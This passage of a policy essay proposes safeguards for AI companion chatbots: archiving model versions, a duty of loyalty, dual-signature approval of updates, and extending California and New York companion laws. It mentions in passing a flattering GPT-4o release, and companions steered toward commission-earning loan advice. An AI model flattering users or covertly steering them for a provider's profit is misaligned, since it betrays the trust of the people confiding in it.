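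Storing weights costs very little by comparison. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That promise might not help if the company went bankrupt. An archive run by someone else would be safer, and it should include the system prompt, filters and memory rules, because the weights are only part of a version. Mara couldn't talk to the archived companion, but if she later complained about advice it gave her in March, an investigator could test the version she had used.

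The archive could also release **copies to users** if the provider closed down. Businesses already make similar arrangements for software they depend on. Creditors would probably object, because a model is worth less to a buyer if every user can get it for free, and Character.AI's models were among the assets at auction. Exporting chats is simpler, and some apps already allow it. This helps a user rebuild a companion elsewhere, but the provider keeps its own copy of the chats unless the user has it deleted.

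**A duty of loyalty** would most directly address the loan. Lawyers may not use what a client tells them against her, and they must keep her secrets even after she leaves. When a lawyer sells a practice, the American Bar Association's model rules require written notice to every client, who then has 90 days to object or take her file elsewhere. Character.AI's November contract instead called for a transfer with no further consent.

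Lange argues that the case for duties like these is even stronger for companion providers, because they design their products to make users open up, whereas a lawyer's client arrives with her troubles. A court could apply the duty to the loan commission without a formal definition of good advice. But someone would first have to discover the commission, and a court would still have to decide whether a loyal companion should help Mara hide her debts.

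**Shared approval** would make harmful changes to Mara's companion less likely. Her phone could accept only versions digitally signed by both the provider and an independent body. If each had an independent 10% chance of accepting a harmful change, both would accept it only 1% of the time. Ordinary users might judge changes poorly, since those who tried the flattering GPT-4o before its release liked it. An auditor would do better, provided the company didn't choose and pay it. The signatures wouldn't prevent the provider's staff from reading her notes.

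**Companion-chatbot laws** in California and New York, as enacted, don't require a provider to tell users that it has changed a companion's character, or to ask them before selling the business along with what they have confided. Such laws have so far concentrated on other dangers. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI if they might otherwise think it human, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Minors get extra protection, including reminders every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires a procedure for suicidal users, along with regular reminders that the companion isn't human. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Both laws would be easy to extend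 to cover changes and sales, and a legal duty has the advantage of applying to every new owner.

Notice and shared approval need an emergency exception, as audits do, but a provider could call almost any change an emergency. The exception could therefore be limited to adding a refusal, switching off a feature or restoring an audited version. A provider could make these changes alone if it told users within a day or so. Mara's provider would still have had to announce the loan recommendations before the first one reached her. These limits would not have protected Li, because a provider could still switch her companion off overnight.
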